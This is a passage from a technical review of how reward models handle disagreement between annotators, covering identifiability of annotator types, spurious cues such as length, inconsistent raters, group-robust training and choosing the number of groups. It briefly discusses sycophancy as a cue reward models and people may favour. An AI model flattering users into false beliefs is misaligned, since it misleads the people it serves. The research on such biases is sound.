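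### Linking labels from the same person

Annotator IDs provide information that anonymous data lack, even if nobody answers the same question twice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that methods that fit a model by minimizing an average loss, which covers most practical training, cannot reliably estimate from anonymous labels how much a reward difference varies between annotator types. Two labels per person on different comparisons are enough for an approximate estimate. The method trains a model to predict the probability that the same person would choose the second response in both of two comparisons. Entering the same comparison twice then gives an estimate of what repeated labels would have shown. This avoids the risk that annotators remember their answers, but the model has to generalize to a case it may never have seen in training.

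The variance of rewards is approximately the variance of the choice probabilities divided by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward difference. This approximation is accurate only when types differ little. In the 80/20 example, it gives 3.4, while the true variance is 2.1.

Linked labels also show which annotators tend to agree across pairs. By the same reasoning as for repeats, the covariance between one person's labels on two pairs equals the covariance of their underlying preferences on those pairs. Persistent disagreement on a single pair could come from two types, ten types or a smooth range of opinion. Recovering the types generally takes more than two labels per person. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier proof covering more than two types relies on at least three comparisons known to come from the same type.

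The richest data-collection design in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* has someone from every type label every pair, which requires knowing the types already. The average reward is then identifiable from the pairs on which all types agree. If two equally common types choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, both choose A 18% of the time and both choose B 8% of the time. The logarithm of 18/8 is 0.81, which is the sum of the two types' reward differences, so the average difference is 0.41. An ordinary fit to the pooled labels would give 0.20.

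The table lists what each way of collecting data makes identifiable, assuming unlimited data and the conditions above.

| Data collected | What becomes identifiable | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way choices on separate pairs | The average preference on each pair, if people with no preference guess evenly | Persistent disagreement and the share with no strict preference |
| Anonymous two-way choices among at least five shared items | The scores and shares of two Bradley-Terry types | Opposed groups and groups of random clickers |
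| One choice among three per person | The distribution of weights, if rewards are linear | Types with nonlinear rewards |
| A second label from the same person on the same pair | Persistent disagreement on that pair | The share with no strict preference, and who sides with whom elsewhere |
| An abstain option | The share with no strict preference | Persistent disagreement |
| Annotator IDs, with two labels per person on different pairs | Which disagreements go together | In general, the number of types and their rewards |
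| Annotator IDs, with many varied comparisons per person | Each person's weights, if rewards are linear | Weights on features that the person's comparisons never varied |

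## Whether inferred groups reflect spurious features or differences in values

In their film-review experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues include a minority that a researcher studying length bias might have tried to remove. They labeled the pairs by rule, choosing the review that a sentiment classifier scored as more positive in 80% of pairs and the shorter review in the other 20%. They treat the 20% as the choices of people who like concise writing, and they judge a language model partly by how well it serves those people.

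Someone given the same labels without this description could interpret them differently. If length and sentiment are unrelated, the minority chooses the shorter review in every comparison and the majority chooses it in half, so it is chosen 60% of the time overall. Open preference datasets favour longer responses by about as much, and many researchers treat this as a bias to correct. By the same reasoning, the film-review labels contain a bias towards brevity. In an ordinary dataset that favours length, the minority's pairs would be bias-conflicting, and developers would use them to teach a reward model to ignore length.

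The two readings call for different reward models. If a fifth of people want short reviews, the reward for those people should rise as reviews get shorter. If length is a spurious feature, the reward should not depend on length at all. Yet both readings give a recorded label the same probability,

$$0.8\,\sigma(m_{\text{sentiment}}) + 0.2\,\sigma(m_{\text{brevity}}),$$

where the two margins come from a reward for positive sentiment and a reward for brevity. In one reading, 0.8 and 0.2 are shares of people. In the other, everyone wants positive reviews, but on a fifth of occasions they go by length instead, perhaps because they are in a hurry. A better fit cannot favour either reading, because the fit is identical.

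With annotator IDs, a developer can tell whether some people always choose the shorter review or everyone does so occasionally. Suppose each person judges 20 pairs in which the shorter review is the less positive one. If everyone goes by length a fifth of the time, fewer than one person in a million will choose the shorter review 15 times or more. If a fifth of people always go by length, a fifth of all annotators will. But those people might want short reviews, be rushing, or have misunderstood the instructions. The developer needs further evidence to tell these cases apart, and also has to decide what the reward is meant to measure.

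### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

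The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes. The table gives the share of pairs with each cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
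| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160%, so a typical pair had more than one cause. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, so people disagree most often about the feature that researchers most often call spurious. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators generally favour long responses but often differ in how much detail they want. The causes also depend on the prompts. Two kinds of refusal divided annotators in a fifth of the MultiPref sample and never in the HelpSteer2 sample, so a clustering algorithm could find a split over refusals in MultiPref but not in HelpSteer2.

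They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not simple noise. The evidence is suggestive, because they inferred the causes from the texts. Two careless annotators can choose differently between a long response and a short one, and a reader would still attribute the disagreement to length. The sample also contained only pairs with disagreement, so it doesn't show whether length differs less when annotators agree. The readers' agreement about the causes was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

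### How much demographics explain

Several studies of how people rate texts suggest that inferred groups often won't follow age, gender or education, even when the groups reflect real differences in values.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict individual ratings of properties such as offensiveness, politeness and sentiment. Their data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The model, which had the same kind of architecture as a reward model, received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an annotator ID, or both.

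On new texts rated by annotators seen in training, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and annotator IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. On new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how older people rate texts, for example, its predictions should also have improved for older people it had not seen. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement on annotators seen in training came mainly from those whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so that their demographic description worked as an ID.

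An earlier study also suggests this. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) added a separate layer for each demographic group to models of individual annotators. The added layers did not significantly improve predictions on the task of detecting toxic content. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of its members.

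Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used regression to separate the effects of annotators from those of texts. They modelled each rating using the annotator's traits, the text's linguistic features and interactions between them, with a separate baseline for each annotator and each text. In two datasets, one on offensive comments and one on hate speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found demographic effects, but it did not include a baseline for each annotator. This can make a large difference because the dataset has about 13,000 ratings from only 262 people. Without those baselines, 50 ratings from one strict older woman are treated as if they came from 50 different older women.

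Some traits mattered for particular texts. For example, older annotators' ratings of offensiveness depended more on hateful words. Comparing average ratings would not reveal such a difference, and a clustering algorithm could find it only if annotators had judged enough relevant texts. Maurer and colleagues' method also shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so their results don't rule out weak demographic effects.

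None of these studies uses preference pairs between chatbot responses. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded such preferences in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and reduced the role of length by telling the chatbots to keep their responses to 50 words. People's ratings still differed when they had asked essentially the same question. One set of near-identical prompts, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

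Longer responses still scored higher within the limit, but length, formatting, refusals and similar features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The other 94% includes differences in values, but also in quality, in how people use the rating scale, and in how carefully they rate.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some apparent groups may consist of people whose answers carry little information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* looks for such answers by comparing the scores that one person gave to the same or similar material. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 comparisons. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 comparisons.

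One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where a person's ratings of identical material differed widely. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases, had made up a judgment on the spot in 14, and had probably misunderstood or misread the task in 4. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers chose these cases because the answers were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common each problem is in the dataset.

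Ratings also varied with wording. When the same person rated two PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only half the gap, or 6.6 points.

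The reversals do not show that the filtered labels are better. Unlike someone who uses the middle of the scale, someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 cannot contradict themselves by 15 points. This may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores. The filter could then remove lenient people along with careless ones, and leniency about harm may well be a difference in values. The paper does not establish whether filtering improves a reward model. It finds that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explain little or none of the inconsistency, so developers could not avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

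Consistent answers also don't prove that annotators differ in values. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers when asked again, and an algorithm may put them in different groups. They might agree completely if the instructions said which meaning to use, in which case the developer would need clearer instructions rather than two reward models.

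### Testing whether the groups persist

It makes sense to check that a group would appear again before asking what it means. The simplest check is to rerun the algorithm from other random starting points, and then on separate halves of each annotator's labels. If people are grouped differently each time, the groups depend on chance. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar check on the PRISM ratings, but for rankings of chatbots rather than groups of people. They repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, and the rankings varied so much that the top ten of the 21 models were hard to tell apart.

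Groups can be stable without being distinct types. Suppose annotators' liking for detail follows a bell curve, and an algorithm splits them into two groups at the middle. If estimates of this preference from two halves of each annotator's labels have a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of annotators will fall in the same group both times. A developer might take that figure as evidence of two types, even though the preference varies continuously.

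People's values may well differ by degree, without forming separate groups. For the project that produced Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, participants chose between a balanced response and two that leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Their average positions varied widely within every country, but had a single peak near the balanced position instead of separate clusters. Some of the spread must be chance, since each person saw only about seven prompts per pair of opposing values. If everyone had chosen at random between the three responses, about one in ten would still have scored in the outer quarters of the scale.

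A stricter test is to predict labels the algorithm was not given. The developer uses some of each annotator's labels to assign them to a group, then checks whether that group's reward model predicts their other labels better than a single reward model for everyone does. If it does, the labels are not just independent noise. Orlikowski and colleagues' result for annotator IDs is an example, although it concerns individuals rather than groups.

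The size of the improvement matters. In the earlier example, two types disagree on 30% of pairs. On those pairs, a single reward model does no better than chance, while each type's own model is right 80% of the time. Perfect assignment would therefore raise accuracy over all pairs by 9 points, and assignment based on 12 labels per person would raise it by about 7. An improvement of half a point would mean that the groups differ very little, that the assignments are poor, or that the reward models have not learned the difference.

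Careless annotators can still make predictable choices. One who always clicks on the longer response without reading it is easier to predict than one who thinks about each pair. Testing for predictability can therefore reject noise, but it can't distinguish a habit from a preference.

Shuffling the annotator IDs shows how much structure an algorithm finds when there are no lasting differences between people. The developer reassigns the IDs at random among labels, keeping the number of labels per ID the same, and repeats the whole analysis. Real IDs should predict clearly better than shuffled ones. In the earlier example where hard EM splits people who have no preference about formatting, shuffled IDs would give the same two clusters, which would show that the clusters arose by chance.

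Shuffling annotator IDs has to account for which prompts each person received. If some annotators judged only cooking prompts and others only law, shuffling IDs across all prompts would mix topics as well as people. The real IDs could then do better than the shuffled ones just because they identify the topic. Shuffling IDs only among labels on the same prompt avoids this, and is possible in Community Alignment because it has prompts that several annotators judged. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so the best option there is to shuffle within topics.

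Published evidence from such comparisons is thin. Kim and colleagues' comparison with random groups, for example, used only scripted annotators.

### Testing whether topics or backgrounds explain the groups

Even groups that pass all these tests may reflect the topics people judged, as in the earlier example of code and cooking. To check, a developer can infer the groups from labels on some topics and test them on others. If someone's choices on cooking questions place them in a group that likes brevity, they should also tend to choose shorter answers about law.

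PRISM shows why this check is needed. Participants wrote their own prompts, and women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, while older people asked more about elections and travel. In Kirk and colleagues' regressions, 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. Inferred groups that split by topic would therefore also differ in age and gender.

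The topic also changed which chatbots people preferred. Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial issues and much lower in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Rankings still differed by region after balancing for conversation type. Mistral-7B, for example, rose seven places among participants in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, because rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people.

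A group can be real even if it does not transfer to other topics, since people who disagree about religion have no particular reason to disagree about recipes. A more informative test would use new prompts about the same issue, with answers that differ in length and format. If the same people stay on the same side, neither the exact prompts nor the style can explain the split. Maurer and colleagues found that the effects of annotator traits and text features varied considerably across four datasets of harmful language, so a pattern found in one dataset may not hold in another, even when the task is similar.

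Researchers can also compare the groups with metadata that the algorithm did not use. If the algorithm separates religious from secular participants without data on their religion, the split is unlikely to be an accident of the algorithm. The comparison should again hold the topic constant, because people of different ages or faiths ask about different things. The lack of a link to demographics is weak evidence against a group, because demographics predict individual ratings poorly.

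Attitudes may be more useful than demographics. Maurer and colleagues report that annotators' attitudes play a strong role in how they rate harmful language. In PRISM's survey, participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. But their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses, so a survey can't simply replace data on people's choices.

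Metadata can also be evidence against an interpretation of a group. If the annotators who choose short responses also spend much less time on each comparison, they are more likely to be hurrying than to value brevity.

### Describing what separates the groups

A group is easier to interpret once someone can say what its members reward. Annotators' own explanations can suggest descriptions to test, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of comparisons. These explanations are not reliable evidence by themselves, because participants in Wu's experiment, described earlier, seldom noticed when the page showed the opposite choice as theirs.

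Another approach starts from the reward model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to describe in plain words what a reward model favours. The training uses pairs of responses with different rewards and has three steps:

1. The explainer reads both responses and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference.
2. A language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
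3. The explainer learns to prefer descriptions that pass both tests, meaning that the reward rises when the behaviour is added and falls when it is removed.

Plausible descriptions often failed. Without this training, 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's descriptions passed both tests, depending on the reward model. The best trained explainers reached 41 to 48%. A developer could apply the same method to each inferred group's reward model and compare the descriptions that pass. Names that researchers give clusters after reading a few examples deserve at least as much suspicion as GPT-4o's descriptions.

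This method shows what a reward model favours, but not whether people want it. An inferred group's reward model might favour long answers because the group's members like detail, or because the long answers they compared happened to be more accurate.

### Changing only the suspected cue

Researchers can separate these explanations by editing responses so that only the suspected cue changes, then asking people which version they prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

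For each cue, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to make the cue stronger, then rewrite it again to remove the cue. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, helps cancel out other changes that rewriting causes. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human preference. They compared these preferences with the choices of four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data.

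On average, the cues had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people mildly disfavored the cues overall while the models favored them. This difference in sign is more informative than the difference in strength, which Bharadwaj and colleagues summarize by describing the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences.

When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. Based on these figures, people could want both, but the test with edited pairs distinguished the two. In those pairs, people preferred lists more strongly than in the training data and jargon less strongly. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs but on only about 15% of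 the list pairs. Jargon therefore looks like a spurious feature that often accompanies good answers, while people seem to like lists for their own sake.

Attempts to remove the cues' influence had matching effects. The researchers trained the reward models further on new pairs in which only the rejected response had the cue. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training taught the reward models to reject a feature people like. It also rose for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

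The test is poorly suited to finding groups because majority votes hide minorities. Suppose 80% of people always prefer the longer version of an answer and 20% always prefer the shorter one. A majority of three randomly chosen people will then favour the longer version about 90% of the time, so the results will barely reflect the minority's preference. The participants were also new to the study, so nobody knows which inferred group they would have belonged to.

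To test an inferred group, a developer would need to show members of each group the same pairs of responses, edited to vary in length, and keep each person's answers. If one group consistently prefers short versions with the same content and the other prefers long ones, length itself divides them. If both groups are indifferent, something that usually accompanies length must have caused the original split. It would also help to include pairs in which the short version leaves out something essential. People who value brevity should usually reject those versions, while people who click on the shorter response without reading will not.

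Edited pairs also have practical limits. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only English questions with a single reply, and they note that artificial edits may not reflect how the cues appear in ordinary writing. It is hard to lengthen an answer without adding information or padding, and people may respond to what was added instead of to the length.

### Whether a taste in style counts as a value

A group may pass every test because its members predictably prefer short answers on any topic when the content is held equal. Researchers still disagree about whether a reward should reflect that preference.

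Gârbacea argues that it should, because the same explanation can suit one reader and be incomprehensible or condescending to another. She also argues that style and values overlap. Someone who likes answers that admit uncertainty may simply enjoy a cautious tone, or may value intellectual humility. If developers removed every preference that shows up in style, they would remove some values too.

Much of the work on debiasing takes the opposite view. He and colleagues look for biases by selecting behaviours that appear unrelated to a response's substantive quality. They add those behaviours to rejected responses and train the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. The case for this approach is strongest when a language model can easily produce a feature. People may like lists because good writers tend to use them for well-organized material. A language model trained on that preference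 can turn any material into a list, so a list no longer indicates good organization.

A stable preference can also conflict with a person's own interests. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. Sycophancy is another example, because agreement is pleasant even when it leaves someone with a false belief.

Gârbacea wants models to adapt to individuals within shared safety limits, not to give everyone what one group likes. Critics of length bias mostly object to a general reward that favours longer responses for every user. A developer can accept both positions by leaving length out of the general reward and letting it affect the reward only for people who have shown they care about it. The positions still conflict over preferences such as sycophancy, which people may hold consistently and still be better off without. No test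 on preference data can settle those cases, because they depend on whether a developer should give people what they choose.

If the same people repeatedly choose short answers, across several topics and when the answers differ only in length, that is evidence that the group prefers brevity as a matter of style. The choice reflects a difference in values only if it expresses something more, such as a principled objection to filling an answer with claims the writer cannot support. The table applies the same reasoning to other results.

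| Pattern of results | Reading it supports | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Groups change with the random seed or between halves of the data | Noise | Too few labels per person can hide a real difference |
| Groups predict new labels no better than groups from shuffled IDs | Noise | The reward models may be too weak to learn the difference |
| People contradict their own earlier answers as often as they disagree with others | Noise | Opinions may have changed between the two occasions |
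| Choices follow a cue in the original pairs, but people in every group are indifferent to it or dislike it in edited pairs | Spurious feature | The edits may have changed something else |
| The same people follow a cue even when it points to a plainly worse answer | Spurious feature, probably from careless labelling | Some people may not recognize the worse answer |
| The same people favour a cue on new pairs, across topics and in edited pairs with equal content | Style preference | The developer must still decide whether to serve it |
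| The same people take opposite sides on an issue when length and format are matched, and their stated views agree with their choices | Value difference | They may be interpreting the instructions differently |
| Groups predict new labels on the original topics but not on others | Undecided | The cause may be the topics, or values that matter only for those topics |
| Groups persist but have no link to demographics | Undecided | Demographics predict individual ratings poorly |
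| A model with several groups fits anonymous labels better than a single model | Undecided | Noise, spurious features and real disagreement can all improve the fit |

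## Training on inferred groups and choosing their number

A developer can use inferred groups to reweight one reward model's training towards the group it serves worst, to train one reward model per group, or to combine the group models into one policy for everyone. Reweighting suits groups of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, but when annotator types have opposite preferences, it only changes which type the model serves poorly.

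Separate reward models avoid that compromise. Shashidhar and colleagues present them as a trade-off between one model per user, which they consider impractical, and one model for all users. Kim and colleagues use EM to fit the clusters and reward models together, so the reward models need no further training afterward. But separate models are useful only if the developer can tell which group a new user belongs to, so a chatbot with no information about its user needs a single policy.

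### Combining group models by min-max regret

Chidambaram and colleagues build such a policy from the models that EM-DPO trains. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy for inferred group $k$ and $r_k$ that group's reward. The group's regret under a shared policy $\pi$ is the average reward it loses when $\pi$ answers instead of $\pi_k$:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

The method minimizes the largest regret of any group, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Chakraborty and colleagues instead maximize the smallest reward, which can give a different answer. Suppose group A's reward could reach 10 and group B's only 2. One policy gives them 5 and 2, and another gives them 9 and 1.5. Maximizing the smallest reward picks the first policy, even though it leaves A 5 points below its best. The largest regret under the second policy is only 1, so min-max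 regret picks that one.

No separate reward model is necessary, because DPO defines $r_k$ through the ratio of $\pi_k$ to the starting model. The version that Chidambaram and colleagues tested repeats two steps:

1. Weight annotator $h$'s pairs by $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{hk}$, where $w_k$ is the current weight of group $k$ and $\gamma_{hk}$ is the membership probability from EM. Train the shared policy on the weighted pairs for a few batches.
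2. Compute every group's regret, and set $w_k$ in proportion to $\exp(0.01\,R_k)$.

They compared the result with a single DPO model and with uniform sampling, which mixes the group policies equally.

| Data | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| | Single DPO model | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
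| | Uniform sampling | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| Personality data | Min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| | Single DPO model | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| | Uniform sampling | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

A regret of zero means the shared policy earned at least as much reward as the group's own policy. This can happen because regret leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. On the personality data, the largest regret is only 17% lower than the single model's, and group 4 does slightly worse.

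These regrets compare the shared policy with the inferred groups' models, not with what real groups want. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret the four GlobalOpinionQA columns as Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, but the personality results also have four columns for a population with only three personalities. If EM had put two countries into one group, a low regret for that group would not mean that either country was well served.

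It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the regret weights. Each annotator's membership probabilities add up to one, so if the groups have equal weights, every annotator does too, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. The published formula gives a group with a regret of 3.18 only 3% more weight than a group with no regret. Even if these increases accumulated over all 20 rounds, the group's weight would be 1.9 times as large. The shared policy also trained on about 160,000 pairs, more than three passes through the GlobalOpinionQA data, so longer training may explain part of its lead.

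### What a group of random labels does

The worst-off group is not always a group that needs help. Suppose an algorithm has put careless annotators together, and their labels are coin flips. A reward model that gives one of their pairs a margin of $m$ has an expected loss of

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m) \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.693.$$

The loss on this group reaches its minimum of 0.693 only at a margin of 0, and a margin of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13. It cannot fall below 0.693 unless the model memorizes individual labels.

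At each step, group-robust training multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the group's loss. If another group's loss is 0.45 and the step size is 0.1, the random group's weight grows relative to the other's by a factor of $e^{0.0243}$ per step, or about elevenfold in 100 steps. If the two groups started with equal weights, the random group would then have 92% of the total, so most of the training effort would go into fitting noise.

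If both groups judged the same kinds of pairs, every nonzero margin raises the random group's loss above 0.693, so the reward model with the best worst-group loss gives all responses to a prompt the same score. A large network may avoid this by memorizing the random labels, but that lowers its training loss without helping it judge new pairs.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi observed the same problem with milder noise in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021). They trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Group-robust training put all its weight on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their alternative, and the trend was the same for a deep network on images of digits.

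The alternative favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. Learning random labels doesn't help the other groups, so a noisy group gets little weight. This works well for spurious features, where the groups share a correct answer. It could do harm with annotator types, because a minority that wants the opposite of what most groups want would also lose weight, since its gradient would oppose theirs.

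Another way to distinguish a group with noisy labels from one the model serves poorly is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group. The coin-flip group has a loss of 0.693, which is also the lowest possible, so no model can do better on it. A poorly served minority with consistent preferences has a large gap between the two losses. Min-max regret takes this gap into account, which is an advantage over minimizing the largest loss. The developer has to estimate the lowest possible loss on new pairs, because a group model that has memorized its training labels would make noise look learnable.

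Other remedies restrict how groups can be weighted. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows extra weight only for groups that a simple rule can pick out, such as one that uses few features. In its tests with added label noise, Just Train Twice mainly upweighted mislabelled examples and memorized them, while the restricted method upweighted only the true minority. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional penalty for departing from equal group weights. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice, with a strength of 0.5, the coin-flip group in the example would settle at 62% of the weight instead of approaching 100%. The method has a guarantee under arbitrary label noise, but only for a single artificial neuron with squared loss.

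### Randomizing the cluster labels

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, measured what happens as group labels get worse. Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that prompt. The personalized version, P-GRPO, instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards in the user's cluster. If rewards average 0.8 in one cluster and 0.3 in another, a reward of 0.5 counts as a failure in the first and a success in the second.

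The task used MovieLens, a dataset of about 6,000 users and the films they watched. An 8-billion-parameter model was given a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick the next film from four candidates. The experimenters sorted the user profiles into ten clusters with k-means, then replaced a growing share of the cluster labels with random ones.

| Training | Share of random labels | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
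|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No clusters | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO | 0% | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| P-GRPO | 25% | 75.2% | 11.7 points |
| P-GRPO | 50% | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| P-GRPO | 75% | 73.9% | 18.7 points |
| P-GRPO | 100% | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

P-GRPO kept nearly two thirds of its gain in accuracy when half the labels were random, and lost the whole gain only when all of them were. The gap between clusters widened sooner. With 75% of the labels random, it was 6 points wider than with GRPO, although average accuracy was still 2 points higher. A developer who watched only the average would have concluded that the bad clusters were helping. Wang and colleagues' figures show the gap rising well above the baseline level, although they describe it as returning to that level.

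They also expected fully random labels to work like a single cluster, because every cluster would then have the same reward statistics. But a single cluster did somewhat better, with 73.0% accuracy and a gap of 10.1 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Even variational preference learning's 3.4-point lead over GRPO in the same tests narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

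The experiment probably understates the harm from wrong groups in preference data. Random replacement spreads errors evenly, whereas a clustering algorithm may assign most of a small minority to the majority's cluster. The experiment's rewards also came from checking which film the user watched, so wrong groups did not corrupt them as they would in reward modelling.

### Choosing the number of groups

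More groups always allow a closer fit to the training data, so the fit alone cannot decide how many to use. A better test is how well the fitted groups predict annotators who took no part in the training. For a new annotator $h$, the score is

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{i\in D_h}\sigma(m_{k,i}),$$

and the developer averages it over all the new annotators. Testing on new labels from the training annotators would favour too many groups, because a group fitted to one person can predict that person well and nobody else.

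The test depends on the product keeping each person's labels together. Suppose two equally common types of annotator choose the first response on disputed pairs with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If each new annotator labels ten such pairs, the average score per annotator is −6.93 for a single group and −5.65 for the correct two. With one disputed label per annotator, both models score −0.69, so the test cannot distinguish them.

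Adding a third group that copies one of the existing two would not change the score with unlimited data, but with limited data it usually lowers the score slightly because each copy learns from fewer labels. Scores for neighbouring numbers of groups often differ by less than the margin of error, so a common rule is to choose the smallest number whose score is within one standard error of the best. A preference type that makes up 2% of people hardly affects the average score, so this rule may merge it into a larger group.

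Chidambaram and colleagues also used validation data, but chose the number of groups by average margin, which can rise when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. Margins peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond that, while accuracy showed no trend. They settled on four for both datasets, one more than the number of personalities. Their validation data came from each of the true groups, and a developer would not normally have such data. Computing resources also matter when choosing the number of groups, since memory use grows in proportion to it and computing time grows at least as fast.

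Under an elbow criterion, the analyst plots the fit against the number of groups and chooses the number where the curve flattens. Often the curve has no clear bend. In Aledo and colleagues' sushi data, adding a second ranking removed 72% of the error, and adding each of the next three removed between 39% and 49% of the remaining error. If there is an elbow, it is at two groups rather than the four they chose.

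Developers can also start with too many groups and merge those that are nearly the same. The comparison should use predicted choice probabilities, because rewards can differ by a constant without changing any choice. If two equally large groups choose a response with probabilities 0.62 and 0.58, merging them raises the average loss by 0.0008 per label. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the increase is 0.19. The average increase over all response pairs can be small even when two groups have an important disagreement, for example if they agree on nearly everything but take opposite sides on religion. It is therefore safer to inspect the response pairs on which their predictions differ most before merging.

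Some models use a prior distribution instead of fixing the number of groups in advance. Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues (2026), in *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, do this for engineering design, where each group, or archetype, is a way of weighing objectives such as cost and toxicity. Their prior assigns weight to groups one at a time, giving each a random fraction of what remains, so the weights of groups that the data do not support shrink towards zero.

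One study tested the effect of assuming the wrong number of archetypes, using preferences simulated from four. Assuming too few did little harm because similar archetypes merged, and assuming too many mainly slowed learning. When there was only one archetype, a method built for a single preference did best, but the mixture stayed competitive. In a separate test on plastics production, where three archetypes made up 40%, 35% and 25% of preferences, the model slightly underestimated the smallest share.

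How much harm merging does depends on the goal. Dubey and colleagues look for one design that maximizes the average reward over all archetypes, and merging two similar archetypes barely changes that average. A developer who wants to serve each group separately would care much more about losing a minority group in a merge.

The MovieLens experiments also varied the number of clusters:

| Clusters | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
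|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 75.2% | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| 15 | 75.2% | 10.2 points |
| 20 | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
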